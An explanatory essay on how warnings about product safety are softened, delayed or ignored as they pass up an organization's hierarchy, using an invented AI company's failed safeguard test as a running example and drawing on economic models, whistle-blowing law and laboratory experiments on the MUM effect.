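# How Bad Safety News Is Distorted on Its Way Up an Organization

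## What can happen to a warning between the engineer and the chief executive

Upward distortion is any change to a message, deliberate or not, as it passes from subordinates to superiors in an organization. Psychologists, economists and management researchers have studied it for decades, especially when the message is bad news. It matters for safety because the people who find a fault are seldom the people who decide whether to sell or launch the product. Managers between the two groups read, shorten and rewrite the messages. As a result, the chief executive may tell the public that a product is safe while staff several levels down doubt it.

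In this invented example, a company is about to release an AI model, and a tester checks the safeguard that should stop it from helping with dangerous requests. The tester writes to the team lead, "The safeguard failed in 3 of 10 trials and we do not know why." The team lead thinks ten trials are too few to justify giving a figure, and tells the head of testing that the safeguard failed in some trials and that the team is looking for the cause. The head of testing has heard that two engineers are trying out a repair, and tells the vice president that testing found some failures and that engineers are fixing them. The vice president has to fit forty items on one page for the chief executive, and nobody has marked this one as serious. The chief executive reads, "Safeguards tested, minor issues being fixed."

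Nobody in the chain lied, and each manager could defend the change they made. The team lead had a point about the number, because three failures in ten trials fit, at the usual 95% confidence level, any true failure rate from about 7% to about 65%. But a range that wide doesn't justify the word "minor", and nobody could honestly promise to repair a fault whose cause was unknown.

Each added level of management is another chance for a warning to be distorted. If each of three managers passes warnings on intact four times in five, about half reach the top intact (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). This calculation assumes that the managers act independently, which real managers do not. One who expects the boss to dismiss a problem may tone it down in advance, while another may forward the tester's own words to the top.

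### Silence, delay, softening and deafness

Silence means not passing a warning on at all, and people can be silent without being afraid of anyone. The tester might have decided that ten trials were not worth reporting, or the team lead might have held the warning until someone ran a hundred.

A warning can be delayed without being reworded. If the tester's sentence reaches the chief executive unaltered a month after the release, it is accurate but of little use. According to *'Why didn't somebody tell me?'* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2004), when large projects go wrong, senior management often takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, to become fully aware of what has happened. Delay is easy to miss afterwards because the files contain a warning to the leader, and only the dates show that it came too late.

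Softening means passing a warning on in weaker words, so that the problem looks smaller or more certainly under control. The invented summary does both, with the words "minor" and "being fixed."

The words "we do not know why" also disappeared on the way up. This is uncertainty absorption, in which a bare conclusion replaces the evidence and its doubts, so the next reader cannot judge how reliable the conclusion is. It often accompanies softening, but it can also make a message harsher. If the team lead had written "the safeguard does not work", the doubt would have disappeared just as completely. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that decision-makers who do not hear how strong or shaky the evidence is "must guess".

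Several of these failures reflect what psychologists call the MUM effect, the tendency to delay, soften or withhold bad news more than good news, even when the messenger did not cause it. The name comes from a 1970 paper by Rosen and Tesser and stands for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages", as *It's More Than Self-Presentation* explains. Researchers have long argued over the motive. Messengers may want to protect their own image, spare the recipient distress, or spare themselves the discomfort of causing it. The motive matters because a promise not to punish messengers does little for a manager who is worried about upsetting the boss. Laboratory experiments have tried to separate these motives.

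The MUM effect is a reluctance to pass on bad news, and it can lead to silence. Whistle-blowing, which is reporting wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, often outside the usual line of command, has been studied separately from both. *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects* combines the three in one model of why people do or do not report that a project is in trouble.

Unlike all of these, the deaf effect happens after the message arrives, when a superior fails to take in or act on the warning. In the invented company, the tester's sentence would reach the chief executive word for word, and the release would go ahead anyway. The term comes from Keil and Robey, who used it in a 2001 study of auditors of computer projects. Cuellar (2007), in *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, defined it as managers' failure "to hear, respond to or accept" reports of problems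 and to change a failing course. This definition groups together a manager who skims the message, one who reads it and thinks the tester is wrong, and one who agrees with the tester and launches anyway.

### Four states of a leader who makes a false safety claim

Suppose the chief executive tells an interviewer, "Our safeguards work." The claim is false, but nobody outside the company can tell how she came to make it. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) describes how both "potential miscommunications" and "outright lies" about an AI product's performance and safety can arise along the long chain of specialized people who build, deploy and sell it. There are four possibilities for what the chief executive had learned before she spoke.

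| State of the leader | What the chief executive knows of the failed trials | Does upward distortion explain it? | Can the claim be sincere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never told | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Told in softened form | "Safeguards tested, minor issues being fixed" | Yes | Yes |
| Told plainly, but unconvinced or willing to go ahead | The tester's own sentence | No | Sometimes |
| Aware that the claim is false | The tester's own sentence, which she accepts as right | No | No |

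A person makes a sincere false claim when they say something false that they believe, for example that a product is safe. When upward distortion keeps a warning from reaching leaders, or softens it on the way, they routinely make such claims.

Even when a warning reaches the chief executive undistorted, she may not believe it. She may read "3 of 10" and think that the trials were much harsher than anything a customer would try, or remember five earlier alarms from the same team that came to nothing. If she then says that the safeguards work, she is sincere, though perhaps foolish, and her false belief is her own doing. Or she may accept the tester's finding and decide that a late release would cost more than the failures will. If she then says that the company weighed the known risks and chose to release, she may be telling the truth. If she says that the safeguards work, she is saying something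 she knows is false. The decision to release is the same either way, so whether she is being honest depends on how she defends it.

Each state also applies to one claim on one date. The same person can be ignorant in March, hear a softened version in April and read the tester's sentence in May. A claim she made honestly in March is no longer honest if she repeats it in June, and many arguments about what leaders "knew" come from failing to separate such dates. Later sections sort the evidence into these four states wherever it is good enough to tell them apart.

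Safety-washing can involve any of these distortions. It means presenting a company, product or line of research as safer than the evidence warrants, knowingly or not, and writers on AI differ over how much intent the word implies. *Beware safety washing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines it as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a big priority for a company. Most of its examples are deliberate, such as a company publicizing its safety team while giving it little power. *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper on the tests that researchers use to measure AI safety, includes this sort of public relations but also "safety by association", in which work counts as safety research because a safety team produced it. This can happen without any intent to mislead. *Safety Washing*, a separate paper on large language models, uses the term for a systematic overestimate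 of the models' safety caused by the tests themselves.

The LessWrong post also describes a scheme from Forbes that sorts people who make inflated claims about AI ethics into four groups: the ignorant, those whose good motives stretched or slipped, those who spin the truth, and brazen liars. The scheme resembles the four states but sorts by honesty, so a leader whom nobody told and a leader who read a softened summary would probably both count as ignorant. Anyone trying to repair the company would want to distinguish these two cases.

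### Why the state matters

A remedy that works in one case can be useless in another. When nobody has told the leader, the organization lacks a way to report upward that doesn't pass through every manager in between. California's SB 53 (2025), reproduced in AGORA, a collection of AI legislation, requires developers of the largest AI models to create one. A large developer must let employees who handle its gravest risks report a danger anonymously, give the person who reported it monthly updates, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. In the invented company, such a report could take up to three months to reach the chief executive, even if a release were days away.

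Softening needs a different remedy, because the message has reached the top but in weaker words. The company could attach the tester's own sentence to the summary, or the chief executive could ask to see it. Neither step helps if she has read the sentence and released the model anyway. In that case, it matters who else can stop a release and whether she has to put her reasons on record. A leader who already knows that the claim is false doesn't need more information, and only penalties or outsiders who can check the claim are likely to change her decision.

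California's SB 53 forbids developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models. The threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Act exempts statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". A California Assembly analysis lists that exemption among the changes that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

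The exemption requires that a claim be made in good faith and be reasonable, and what a chief executive knew or believed affects each part differently. If she knew her claim was false, she did not make it in good faith. If nobody told her about the failures, she may have spoken in good faith, but it may not have been reasonable to say "our safeguards work" without asking to see a test result. If she read the warning and disbelieved it, much would depend on her reasons. The Act puts the duty on the developer, not its chief executive, and its definitions do not settle whose good faith counts when a tester knows about the failures and the person speaking for the company does not.

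Executives can also find it convenient to say they were not told. *Changing banking for good* (2013), a report by the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, followed the banking scandals of the 2000s and early 2010s. It found that the heads of British banks mainly gave ignorance as their excuse for failures on their watch, and that this ignorance was "not always accidental". Executives knew they would not be punished for what they could not see, the report said, and "promptly donned the blindfolds". Those who could not plausibly claim ignorance argued that everyone had been party to the decision, so no one person was to blame. The Commission called this the Murder on the Orient Express defence, after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects did it.

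Banks had therefore given their leaders a reason not to know about problems. The Commission proposed to reverse this incentive by assigning each key responsibility to a named senior person, who after a failure would have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent it. It also wanted the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit to have a direct line to the board, to address a different problem, that people with bad news cannot get it to the top. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Banking* (2013), a speaker said the aim was to end the "Macavity defence" of "I didn't know" or "I wasn't there", named after T. S. Eliot's cat, who is never at the scene of the crime.

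Leaders can keep themselves from hearing bad news even when they aren't thinking about regulators. Comfort-seeking is the habit of looking for information that confirms all is well, and a leader who has it teaches subordinates to send that kind of information. Problem-sensing is the habit of looking for signs of trouble, including from informal and uncomfortable sources. A chief executive who only ever asks whether the release is on schedule can truthfully say that nobody told her about the safeguard, but she is partly responsible for not being told.

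A leader who claims not to have known about a warning may be telling the truth, even when the excuse is convenient. Large organizations do lose warnings, and a message that looks unmistakable after a disaster may have arrived among two hundred others. To settle a particular case, investigators need dated drafts, lists of who received them, and minutes of what the leader asked and was told.

### What each kind of evidence can show

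Economic models can show that distortion arises even when everybody behaves sensibly, given what they stand to gain or lose by speaking, but not how often it happens. Laboratory experiments are better at identifying causes, because the experimenter knows exactly what the messenger knew and can vary one thing at a time, though the messenger usually has no career at stake. Surveys and company records cover people whose careers are at stake, but they rely on what people admit or what somebody wrote down, and a decision to stay silent is rarely recorded.

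Observers at hospital board meetings can see what leaders ask for, and so can tell when they are seeking reassurance. The clearest evidence of softened warnings and lost uncertainty comes from cases where both a full report and its summary survive, because a reader can compare them and count what the summary left out. This comparison doesn't show what the person who read the summary came to believe.

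Official inquiries have the best chance of showing which of the four states a particular leader was in, because many of them can demand documents and question witnesses. They can trace a single warning up through a hierarchy, as inquiries did into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, General Motors' faulty ignition switches and the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software. Inquiries into the intelligence on Iraq's weapons also had to look for politicization, in which pressure from above shapes intelligence judgments to suit what policymakers want to hear or say. But because inquiries follow disasters, they seldom examine the warnings that prevented one. Many of their witnesses also have good reason to say that nobody told them.

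Much of the evidence about AI companies is weaker. It comes from press reports, accounts by former employees, and system cards, the documents in which a company reports the tests and risks of a model it releases. A system card can show what the company told the public, and a former employee can describe what people lower down believed at the time. But placing a chief executive in one of the four states requires evidence of what information had reached that person before the claim.

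## Economic models of subordinates who tell superiors what they want to hear

If the invented company had six managers in the chain instead of three, a warning would reach the top intact 26% of the time (0.8⁶ = 0.26) instead of about half. The economists Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), and Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), described how distortion builds up as messages pass through a hierarchy. Oliver Williamson used the same idea in 1967 to explain why firms cannot grow without limit, since each added level weakens control from the top.

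This arithmetic doesn't explain why bad news in particular gets lost. Suppose managers rate a risk from 0 to 100, and each of six managers moves the figure by 5 points before passing it on. If each is as likely to move it up as down, the errors partly cancel, and the final figure is typically about 12 points off (5 × √6), too high as often as too low. A chief executive could get close to the truth by averaging the figures from many separate chains of managers. If all six managers move it down, the final figure is 30 points too low, and averaging many such chains doesn't reduce the error.

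*Horizontal or Vertical?* (2026) models how managers divide their attention, and the only errors in its reporting chain are random. One worker reports to another, who combines the report with his own observations and passes the result to a decision-maker. Meetings add noise, though longer meetings add less. The decision-maker's information is less precise as a result, but it is not biased towards good news. Errors lean towards good news only if somebody in the chain gains from it, and most of the other models are about why somebody would gain.

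### Pay that rewards agreement

A worker can have a reason to tell a manager what she already believes, even when she wants the truth. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) traces this to the way firms pay people. A manager asks a worker for an estimate, for example of how often a safeguard fails. Working harder makes his estimate more accurate, but she cannot see how hard he works. She would like to pay him for being right, but the true figure may not be known for years, if ever. She can only compare his report with her own rougher estimate, so she pays him more when the two are close.

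This works well as long as the worker has no idea what the manager thinks. Both are estimating the same true value, so he is most likely to come close to her estimate if he works hard and reports what he finds. Once he has a clue to her opinion, he has an incentive to misreport. If his tests point to a failure rate of 30% and he expects her estimate to be 10%, he can earn more by reporting less than 30%. The manager then gets part of her own opinion back, presented as his findings.

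A bigger bonus produces more conformity because it rewards agreement. Suppose a worker's findings put a risk at 30%, while his manager believes it is 10%. Suppose also that his lost bonus grows with the square of the gap between his report and her opinion, and his discomfort at misreporting grows with the square of the gap between his report and his findings. If the bonus and the discomfort matter equally to him, he reports 20%. If a bigger bonus makes agreement matter three times as much, he reports 15%. The bigger bonus may also lead him to test more carefully, but he then reports the better evidence less accurately. With no bonus, he has no reason to shade his report, but also no reason to work hard. Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to give up incentive pay to keep workers honest, and that the desire to conform probably leads firms to centralize decisions.

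Other economists have disputed how general this is. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, found that a better-designed contract can get the worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully. If they are right, yes-men result from the contracts that firms happen to write. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that the manager in the yes-men model ought to hide her opinion until the report is in, whereas real bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make their opinions plain. He suggested they do this because most bosses have bosses too. A senior manager may judge a junior one by whether her subordinates agree with her, which gives her a reason to tell them what to think while appearing to welcome dissent. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why the problem gets worse with more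 levels.

Managers may also keep quiet about what they know because a worker who hears it may put less effort into finding out more, as modeled in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013). In that model, the worker's reward depends on whether the manager's final estimate is close to the truth, as when clinical trials show whether a company has designed a safe drug. When the truth comes out quickly, a firm can pay for accuracy, and the worker gains nothing by flattery. Firms have no such check on rare and catastrophic failures, because a safeguard can be badly flawed for years before anyone outside the testing team finds out.

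Some incentives push workers to disagree. Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men* describes people who defy instructions to show that they have good information of their own. Prat found that observing an agent's actions as well as their consequences can instead encourage conformity and leave the superior worse off.

A firm could also pay for bad news directly, so that a worker who sees early that a project will fail loses nothing by saying so. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) showed that the boss can get this early warning at no extra cost only if she then does nothing that affects the project's outcome. If she steps in, the outcome depends less on how hard the worker tried at the start, which weakens his incentive to try. Safety warnings are meant to make somebody step in, so a company should expect some extra cost in getting them.

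### When a subordinate wants the boss to worry less

Subordinates may also shade their reports because they want a different decision than their boss does. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out what such a subordinate can credibly tell a boss who knows about the disagreement. Economists call this "cheap talk", because the messages carry no direct penalty and the boss cannot check them.

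Suppose a risk can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only the subordinate knows the actual value. The boss chooses a level of precaution and wants it to match the risk. The subordinate wants it to be 0.1 lower than the risk. Each one's loss is the square of the gap between the level chosen and the level they wanted.

The subordinate cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the boss believed every number, he would report 0.1 too low. She would learn to add 0.1, he would start subtracting 0.2, and the numbers would soon be meaningless. Crawford and Sobel proved that he can reveal only which interval the risk falls into. This example allows at most two intervals, so he has only two messages, "acceptable" and "serious".

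The cutoff *x* between the two messages depends on the subordinate's preferences. When the boss hears "acceptable", she sets precaution at the middle of the lower interval, *x*/2. When she hears "serious", she sets it at (1 + *x*)/2. If the risk is exactly *x*, the subordinate must be indifferent between the messages, so the precaution he wants, *x* − 0.1, must lie halfway between her two responses. Then *x* − 0.1 = (2*x* + 1)/4, so *x* = 0.7. The boss should therefore infer a risk of 0.35 from "acceptable" and 0.85 from "serious". A third message is impossible because each interval must be 0.4 shorter than the one below it. Three such intervals need a scale longer than 1.2, and this one runs from 0 to 1.

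A smaller disagreement can also distort advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who shares the boss's aims, except that he ignores what she would gain by rejecting every project. He sometimes recommends a project that looks better to her even when another would be better for both of them. A tester who fears that the boss will approve no repair might likewise recommend the repair that is easiest to approve.

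### Why a boss who discounts flattery can still go wrong

Economists' main objection to the idea that flattery misleads leaders is that a rational boss expects it. She knows that subordinates call any risk up to 0.7 "acceptable", so she infers a risk of 0.35, the true average. She loses detail but does not underestimate risk on average. If all leaders reasoned this way, upward distortion would leave them unsure about risks and would seldom lead them to claim sincerely but falsely that a product is safe.

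However, a boss has to learn to discount what her subordinate tells her. If she trusts him fully, she assumes that he says "acceptable" whenever the risk is below 0.5, so she infers a risk of 0.25 when he says it and 0.75 when he doesn't. At a risk of 0.6, he wants a precaution of 0.5, halfway between her two responses, so he now says "acceptable" up to 0.6. The average risk when he says it is then 0.30. If she notices and corrects her inferences to 0.30 and 0.80, he says "acceptable" up to 0.65. As both keep adjusting, the cutoff approaches 0.7.

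| The boss | "Acceptable" covers risks up to | She infers | True average | Her average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the subordinate fully | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.026 |
| Discounts correctly | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.031 |
| Gets no report | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.083 |

The trusting boss is too optimistic by 0.05 after either message, but her decisions are slightly better on average because her trust keeps the cutoff nearer the middle of the scale, where two messages carry the most information. Discounting the reports would remove her optimism but also make them less informative.

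To discount a report correctly, the boss also needs to know how far the subordinate's preferences differ from hers. Suppose half of her subordinates want the same precaution as she does, half want 0.1 less, and she cannot tell them apart. Her best estimate after hearing "acceptable" is now about 0.30, but the true average is 0.27 when the report comes from a subordinate who shares her aims and 0.32 when it comes from one who doesn't. Her estimate is right on average across the whole staff, but too high for the first group and too low for the second, which matters if someone in the second group is responsible for a product about to go on sale.

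A boss can similarly infer bad news from silence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. In those models, a chief executive who knows that a tester is withholding a result should assume that it is bad. Testers with middling results then have a reason to report them, so that she doesn't assume the worst, until only those with the worst results stay silent. This reasoning fails if she doesn't know whether anyone ran a test, because silence may mean that there is nothing to report.

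### The honest adviser who plays a danger down

Discounting can even silence people who share the boss's aims. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, although she suspects him of a bias towards one decision. The leading example is a social scientist who thinks affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism and worries that saying so will make him look racist. The same reasoning applies to a safety tester whose boss suspects he is an alarmist.

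Suppose a product is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and a tester's evidence is right 80% of the time. His boss thinks there is a 50% chance that he is an alarmist who wants as much precaution as possible, whatever the evidence. If alarmists always say "dangerous" and honest testers report what they find, she puts the chance of danger at 60% after a warning. If she were sure he was honest, she would put it at 80%.

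When the truth later comes out, she revises her opinion of him. If the warning was a false alarm, the chance that he is honest falls from 50% to 17%. If the warning was correct, the chance still falls, to 44%, because an alarmist was certain to give it and an honest tester would have given it only 80% of the time. A report of "safe" would have proved him honest.

An unbiased tester who finds a problem has a reason to report "safe" anyway, because a warning could make him look like an alarmist and he wants his boss to listen to him next time. Morris showed that this can happen even if the tester cares only about good decisions. If later decisions matter enough to him, no information gets through. The more often unbiased testers say "safe", the more a warning suggests that the tester is an alarmist, so alarmists stop giving warnings too, and the boss learns nothing from either report.

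Morris concluded that decision-makers can still gain by considering an adviser's reputation. Suspicion restrains biased advisers and helps identify them, and either benefit can outweigh the loss of honest advice. The effect on warnings depends on which bias the boss suspects. If she suspected her staff of playing risks down, a tester could build up his reputation by giving warnings. The model therefore predicts softened warnings where leaders regard safety staff as alarmist.

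### Reports that pass through other people

In a large organization, the boss rarely hears directly from the tester. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to a chain of people who pass messages along, each with their own view of what the boss should do. In this model, when nobody in the chain randomizes, the order of the intermediaries makes no difference and no chain conveys more than a direct conversation would.

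Suppose the subordinate in the earlier example reports to the boss through a manager, who hears only "acceptable" or "serious" and wants precaution 0.2 lower than the boss does. When he hears "serious", the average risk is 0.85 and he would like precaution of 0.65. The boss will set it at either 0.35 or 0.85, and 0.85 is closer to what he wants, so he passes the warning on. He starts changing "serious" to "acceptable" only if he wants precaution more than 0.25 lower than the boss does, and once he does that every time, she learns nothing from his reports.

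This result differs greatly from the 26% calculated for six levels. Any number of managers who lean by less than 0.25 would pass the warning on unchanged, even though some of them lean further than the person who wrote it. But a single manager who leans by more than 0.25 would stop it entirely. In this model, a company that wants to hear bad news would do better to find the one person who blocks it than to remove a level of management.

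An intermediary can help when reports are randomized. The *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) gives formulas that allow a case in which the subordinate wants precaution to be 0.3 lower than the boss does, a gap so large that she would learn nothing from talking to him directly. He reports instead to a cautious manager, who wants precaution to be 0.1 higher than the boss does. The manager passes on every "serious" and randomly changes "acceptable" to "serious" three times in eight. The subordinate is now willing to admit to risks above 0.8, because even "acceptable" might reach the boss as "serious". She estimates the risk at 0.4 when she hears "acceptable" and 0.6 when she hears "serious", and her average squared error is 12% lower than if she learned nothing. The gain is small and depends on the manager exaggerating at exactly the right rate.

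Ambrus and his colleagues also described a way around a manager who blocks bad news. In their example, the subordinate reports to two strongly biased managers at the same time, and each reports separately to the boss. If the two reports differ, the boss assumes the most extreme case, which neither manager wants. In the safety example, that is the highest possible risk, so neither manager could gain by being the only one to soften the report. The arrangement fails if the managers agree beforehand to say "acceptable". A boss who has never stopped a release may also have trouble convincing anyone that she would assume the worst.

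*Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* concerns someone who must persuade each person in a hierarchy before a message can reach the top. Two natural strategies are to focus on the immediate superior or on whoever is hardest to persuade. A tester who follows the second may write the warning for a sceptical vice president rather than for the chief executive, who will make the decision.

### When nobody wants to know

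The models so far assume that superiors want the truth. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models groups whose members may prefer not to face it. Everyone sees the same warning, so nobody has private information to report or conceal. Each person can accept the warning or deny it by ignoring it, explaining it away or forgetting it. Denial is tempting because people enjoy feeling hopeful while they wait to see how a project turns out, but it leads them to continue projects they should have stopped.

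Whether denial pays depends on what colleagues do. Suppose a project is worth 100 in good conditions and −100 in bad ones, and good conditions have an 80% chance. A person's own decision to carry on determines 20% of what the project brings them, and their colleagues' decisions determine the other 80%. Carrying on costs 10 in effort, and people give the hope or dread they feel while waiting a quarter of the weight of the outcome itself. When bad news arrives, Bénabou's formulas give each person these payoffs:

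| | Face the news and stop | Deny it and carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues face it and stop | 0 | −5 |
| Colleagues deny it and carry on | −100 | −95 |

If everyone else stops, someone who faces the news loses nothing. If everyone else carries on, a realist loses 80 because of them and another 20 from dreading the loss while waiting, for a total of 100. Someone in denial loses 110, including the effort, but gains 15 from hope in the meantime, for a net loss of 95. So people face bad news when their colleagues do and deny it when their colleagues do, though everyone would be better off in a group that faced it. Bénabou called this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

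Both kinds of group are possible only if the chance of bad conditions, times the gap between the good and bad outcomes, is smaller than the part of the loss that colleagues cause. Here 0.2 × 200 = 40 is smaller than 0.8 × 100 = 80. The weight people put on hope must also fall within a certain range, about 0.21 to 0.30 in this example. Denial does not spread if carrying on still benefits colleagues when conditions are bad, as with a team that keeps its spirits up in a losing match. Bénabou expected the worst delusions in projects with new and complex technology, a likely profit and a small chance of disaster, especially if the people involved cannot easily leave.

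In a hierarchy, the leader's attitude has more influence than anyone else's. Workers can lose their jobs if a manager ignores a warning, but she loses little if they ignore one. Workers therefore tend to adopt her realism or denial, while theirs affects her much less. Warnings can then be lost in a way the other models leave out, because a subordinate who has adopted the leader's optimism can sincerely report that all is well.

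Someone who raises bad news again after people have committed themselves only spoils their hopes, so they refuse to listen. Bénabou called this the curse of Cassandra, after the Trojan prophetess whom nobody believed. His model gives an economic explanation of one form of the deaf effect. He argued that an organization should still protect dissenters in advance, for example through whistle-blower rules or an appointed devil's advocate. People who know that bad news will come up again have less to gain by denying it now, so protecting dissenters is worthwhile even if everyone would later prefer to silence them.

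In another version of the model, people avoid information before it arrives, which resembles comfort-seeking. Avoidance spreads when the people who stay ignorant then take risks that fall on others. The objection that leaders discount flattery does not apply to a boss who avoids information, because she does not want to correct an optimistic report.

### Tests of the models and recent work

Surveys and company records show that distortion happens, but they rarely show which of these mechanisms produced it. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had formally studied motivated beliefs at the level of a whole firm. His best evidence concerned the American housing bubble, where Cheng and colleagues (2012) found that mid-level managers in mortgage securitization were more likely to buy a house at the peak, and slower to sell as prices fell, than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other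 industries. People who privately expected a crash would probably not have bought then, so the managers seem to have been sincerely mistaken rather than deceitful. This fits Bénabou's account, but it cannot show whether the managers picked up their optimism from superiors or formed it separately.

Experiments on how individuals take in news support a different part of his model. Eil and Rao (2011) gave people repeated evidence about how their IQ or attractiveness ranked against others'. Participants adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news and much more accurately after good news. The bias disappeared when the rank was assigned at random and so implied nothing about them. Managers who have built a product may find news about its faults just as personal, but the experiment did not involve reporting to superiors.

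*Dysmemic Pressure* (2025) applies the older models to an engineer who needs to give an honest assessment and a manager who needs a positive project status report to protect headcount and avoid difficult conversations. It treats formal reporting systems, metrics and dashboards as commitments that limit what people can choose to leave out. For example, a company that has agreed to report every failed trial on a dashboard can less easily decide later that the failures are too few to mention.

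*Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (2026) models a firm that uses AI to handle reports from workers whose aims differ from its own, and can choose how much workers know about a project before they report. In one calculated example, the gain over direct communication was only about 3.3% of the firm's loss. In another, workers were about 3.7% worse off on average when the firm chose what they learned at the start instead of telling them everything.

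## Laboratory experiments on passing bad news

Yes-men slant their reports because firms pay them to agree. In laboratory experiments, people also hold back bad news when they are not paid to, when they did not cause it, and when they have only just met the person it concerns.

### The message for Glenn Lester

In a 1970 experiment, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, the psychologists who named the MUM effect, told participants that they would be comparing deodorants, a cover story described in The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*. While a participant was working, someone came in with a message for another participant, Glenn Lester, who was not there. Some participants heard that Lester had to call home immediately for very good news, and others heard that the news was very bad. The experimenters then left, supposedly to look for Lester, and soon afterwards he walked in. He was secretly working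 with the experimenters, who wanted to know how much of the message the participant would tell him.

In *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984), 35 of the 36 participants told the recipient that there was a message for him. When the news was good, 82% also told him so, compared with only 26% when it was bad, even though he asked whether they knew anything more about the call. These percentages are consistent with 14 of 17 people and 5 of 19. If the type of news made no difference, a gap this wide would occur by chance in about one in a thousand experiments. Nine participants with good news told him everything as soon as he came in, but only two with bad news did.

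Both groups reported feeling equally responsible for passing on the message and confident that they had understood it, so thinking it was somebody else's job doesn't explain why people held back the bad news. They softened the message by passing on the instruction and leaving out the unpleasant part. This did Lester little harm because he would learn the rest when he called home, but a manager who receives a softened report may have no other way to learn what was left out.

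Tesser, Rosen and Conlee followed this in 1972 with an experiment on who gets told the news. A participant sat in a waiting room with two people, one of whom was expecting news. Both stepped out, a call came with the news, and one of them returned. When the person expecting the news returned, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. When the other person returned, 85% told him about the call and whether the news was good or bad. Participants were willing to talk about bad news but less willing to tell the person it affected. In a company, all the testers might know that a safeguard had failed while the vice president whose launch depended on it did not.

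### Delays, lost postcards and false test scores

In 1971 Tesser, Rosen and Tesser looked for the same reluctance at an agency that decided on aid for disabled people. Its staff took longer to tell applicants about a refusal than about an award. These were real decisions that affected people's lives, but the study covered only 27 applicants. Its p-value was below .08, meaning that if there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance less than 8% of the time. Researchers usually want less than 5%, so the result is suggestive at best.

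In another field experiment, the messenger and recipient never met. O'Neal, Levine and Frank (1979), in *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each card carried good or bad news for its addressee, and the news was either important or trivial. People returned more of the cards with good news than bad news, but only when the news was important, and not in Madrid.

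Most later experiments used false test results. In one by the communication researcher Jayson Dibble (*On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, 2008), 228 students worked in pairs. One student took a test of "social perception", and the other reported the score, which a computer had picked at random between 10 and 90. Dibble used video recordings to time how long the messenger waited before speaking.

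| Score | Average wait before speaking | Messenger's reluctance (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Low (10–36) | 3.85 seconds | 4.48 |
| Middling (37–63) | 2.79 seconds | 2.70 |
| High (64–90) | 2.15 seconds | 1.75 |

Earlier experiments had left open whether people who pass on good news faster than bad are avoiding the bad news or hurrying to deliver the good. Dibble and Timothy Levine included middling scores to find out, and *Breaking Good and Bad News* (2010) reports that messengers did both. They waited about a second longer to report a low score than a middling one, and about 0.6 seconds longer to report a middling score than a high one. The delay grew steadily as scores fell, with no sharp cutoff below which messengers treated the news as bad. People can therefore pass on an ordinary result a little more slowly than a good one, even if nobody thinks of it as a warning.

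The gap was far bigger in an earlier experiment with 165 pairs of women, some friends and some strangers. One woman in each pair marked her partner's test, then crossed a hallway to report the score, which the experimenter had secretly set at 30% or 85%. Messengers took an average of 137 seconds to deliver a low score and 100 seconds for a high one. Marking may explain some of the difference, because a 30% sheet has 14 wrong answers to check off and an 85% sheet has three. Dibble doubted that marking could explain more than 30 seconds of the difference, but when he later left it out of the timing, the gap shrank to 1.7 seconds.

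The videotapes from this experiment may be more relevant to safety reports than the timings. Eleven messengers questioned whether the test was valid, and all of them were delivering a low score. Messengers with low scores also reported double-checking the answers much more often than those with high scores. A tester whose safeguard has just failed three trials should check that the trials were sound. But if testers look for mistakes only in bad results, they will correct errors that made the product look dangerous and miss errors that made it look safe. The summary can then become too optimistic without anyone misreporting a finding.

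### Protecting oneself or sparing the other person

Experiments on the motive behind the MUM effect have mostly tested whether messengers want to protect their own image or spare the recipient.

Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tested these explanations in 1987. Participants had to tell someone that he or she had passed or failed an intelligence test. Some believed the test-taker could see them, and others believed they were out of sight. Participants were slow to give the result only when it was bad and they thought they were visible. Bond and Anderson reasoned that if participants had simply hated causing pain, they would have hesitated out of sight as well, and concluded that the reluctance was a public display.

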